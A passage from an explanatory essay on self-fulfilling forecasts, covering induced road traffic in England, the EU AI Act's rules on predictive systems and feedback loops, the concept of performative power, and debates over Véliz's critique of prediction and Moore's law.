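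In 1994 an official advisory committee on trunk roads concluded that new roads often induce traffic, meaning journeys that people would not otherwise have made by car. Officials assessing new schemes had generally assumed that a new road would only take traffic from other roads. But a faster road lets people live further from work, drive to a larger shop or give up the train. Building roads therefore helps to produce the traffic that planners forecast, and the extra cars reduce the time that a new road saves.

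How far the forecast fulfils itself depends on how much traffic a new road induces. A 2018 review for the Department for Transport estimated that traffic on England's main roads grows by about 2% for every 10% increase in capacity, and by more in congested places. At that rate, a government that expected 10% more traffic and expanded road capacity by 10% would cause about a fifth of the growth. Most of the growth would have happened anyway, but the induced traffic is enough to undermine the case for some schemes.

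Governments cut the road programme several times in the 1990s because of the committee's findings, protests against new roads and a lack of money. By 2024 traffic was only about 45% above its 1988 level, far below even the lowest forecast. The cuts can't explain most of the gap, because even if the government had made the whole network 50% larger, induced traffic would have added only about ten percentage points. The forecasters had mainly overestimated how much more people would want to drive, and building for their forecasts would have left the country with a lot of spare road.

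The department now publishes several traffic projections based on different assumptions. In 2022 it rejected "predict and provide" in its policy for new development beside main roads, and the December 2024 version of England's national planning policy calls for a "vision-led" approach. A developer first describes the kind of place the new housing should be, such as one where most children can walk to school, and then provides the paths, buses and roads needed for that.

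Forecasts can still affect what they predict under this approach, since a developer who expects few cars and builds few parking spaces will probably get fewer cars. But the expectation is now an openly stated goal, which residents can dispute without having to challenge a traffic model. A developer may still favour a hopeful vision because it reduces what they must spend on roads. If the buses never come, residents will drive anyway and sit in queues. The 2024 policy guards against this by asking planners to consider all reasonable future scenarios when they judge the effect on roads. It is too recent for anyone to have compared the new estates with their visions.

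### What the EU's AI Act requires

The rules on ratings, budgets and roads each concern one kind of forecast, but the *EU AI Act* (2024) covers predictive software in many fields. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. But the requirements for high-risk systems, which matter most for public services, will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

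The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, days before they were due to take effect, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields affected. An employment office that began scoring job-seekers today would have about a year before the Act's main safeguards applied.

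One rule bans using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and the principle of judging people on what they actually do. The reasons given there do not include the possibility that such predictions fulfil themselves.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system may still support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, though it then counts as high-risk. The ban also does not cover predictions of where crime will happen if they do not profile individuals, so European police could still use software like PredPol. The forum also describes OxRec, a reoffending score that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000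 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the Dutch justice ministry told the service to correct it or stop using it. About a year after the EU bans began, the forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

Some of the requirements due in December 2027 are relevant to self-fulfilling scores. Staff must be able to override a high-risk system and must be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article on human oversight does not require anyone to count how often staff override the system, though that count would have been the best evidence in the Austrian case. Providers must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, but an office may need to wait a year or more to learn whether a score harmed someone's chances of work.

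The Act also tells developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This describes quite well how police patrols shape crime records, but it fits withheld help badly, because the records of people refused training are accurate and an engineer looking for biased data would find none. A system might not count as continuing to learn if its owner replaces it every two years with a newly trained version, though each version would learn from the same records. Khosrowi and colleagues argue that performative predictions give regulators new responsibilities, and this sentence about feedback is the closest the Act comes to recognising them.

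Lock-in matters under the EU AI Act only when the Commission is considering whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list. The Commission must then take into account whether the results are easy to reverse and whether people can reasonably opt out. An agency that already uses a listed system doesn't have to show that its decisions are reversible. The listed uses chiefly concern decisions about individuals, so the list mostly excludes forecasts of growth, traffic or population, as well as ministers' private questions to chatbots.

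### Measuring a forecaster's influence

A regulator who wanted to write special rules for influential forecasters would need to know which ones they are. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed performative power for this purpose in 2022. Competition authorities usually begin by defining a market and measuring a firm's share of it, which is difficult for a search engine or a social network that charges its users nothing. Performative power, the greatest average effect that a forecaster could have on people's outcomes, needs no market. In symbols, for a forecaster with a set F of possible actions and a population of N people,

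performative power = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)],

where z(u) is person u's outcome as things stand, z_f(u) is the outcome if the forecaster takes action f, E takes the average over chance, and Σ adds up the whole population.

The usual checks on accuracy are enough if this number is small. If it is large, accuracy is a poor guide, and a regulator has reason to ask for more, such as a comparison group, a lasting record of every forecast, or a second supplier. Hardt and his colleagues also show that competition can reduce this power, because people who can go elsewhere will not put up with much. Job-seekers have only one public employment office, so a score used there can have a lot of power even if the company that sells it is tiny.

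An average can hide large effects on a small group. Suppose an office scores 100,000 people, and the most drastic change it could make to its software would shift 8,000 people's chances of work by 15 percentage points and leave everyone else's unchanged. The average shift would be only 1.2 points. A regulator would do better to measure the effect on people near the cut-off as well. The regulator would also have to choose which outcome to measure, since a score might hardly affect whether people find work but still determine what kind of work they get.

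Nobody can observe the most drastic action that a forecaster could take, so measurements from real changes give only a lower bound on the forecaster's influence. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt measured how volunteers' clicks changed when a browser extension rearranged their search results, which didn't require the search company's cooperation. No one has published such a measurement for an AI system that advises a government, but replacing one model with another would provide a similar opportunity.

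A forecaster's power comes largely from what others do with the forecast, so legislators can reduce that power by changing the laws that tie decisions to the forecast. The reforms to credit ratings and EU budgets were attempts to do this.

### Whether governments should rely on prediction at all

The philosopher Carissa Véliz wants societies to rely more on preparation than on prediction. In Computer Says Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, an October 2026 podcast about her book *Prophecy*, she calls a prediction "a command disguised as a description". She argues that facts belong to the past and the present, so a statement about the future is at best an educated guess. She adds that people usually predict because they want something. For example, someone who tells a friend it will rain may be telling them not to go for a walk. She mainly criticises technology executives who announce that AI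 will soon do everybody's job. If companies believe this, they buy the executives' products and reorganise around them, and the prediction comes true.

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), writing from a computer science perspective, argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that predictions tend to present the future as fixed, and that governments should use AI to explore a range of possible futures. She also warns that very accurate forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers and markets, but gives no example of this happening.

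Véliz's definition clearly fits some forecasts, but it covers too much. A forecaster who profits from an outcome and can help bring it about deserves the suspicion she recommends, and Durham's category D worked as an order, whatever the planners thought it was. But a weather app whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time gives its users a reason to take an umbrella, and they are free not to. Some of the most forceful predictions, such as credit ratings, get much of their force from rules and contracts.

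Preparation still requires some prediction. A health ministry with money for one stockpile has to decide whether a new influenza is more likely than a new coronavirus. The Thames planners prepared for several sea levels, but they used climate models to help choose the range. Sarma and colleagues, who put preparation first, still think that some forecasting inputs, such as trends in computing power, are informative about the near future.

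Defenders of shared forecasts reply more strongly that a forecast can bring about something good by getting people to work towards it. Their usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would go on doubling every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Each new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and software from many companies, and none of them wants to invest years before the others are ready. From the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps of what the next generation would need and when. The prediction helped to make itself true, and few people regret that.

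How much the roadmap helped is uncertain, because no similar industry went without one, and smaller components would have been profitable anyway. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That suggests the industry was working to a schedule, since an easy trend would not have needed so many more people. The shared forecast may also have kept some of those researchers from trying designs that did not depend on shrinking components, and nobody knows what they would have found.

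Véliz and the defenders of Moore's law are partly describing different situations. The firms that followed the chip roadmap helped to write it, revised it every two years or so, and could lose money if it was wrong. The industry stopped publishing it in 2016, when few manufacturers could still afford to keep up. The people of Hamsterley Colliery had no part in writing the forecast for their village, and when it proved wrong they needed a minister's permission to build fifty houses.
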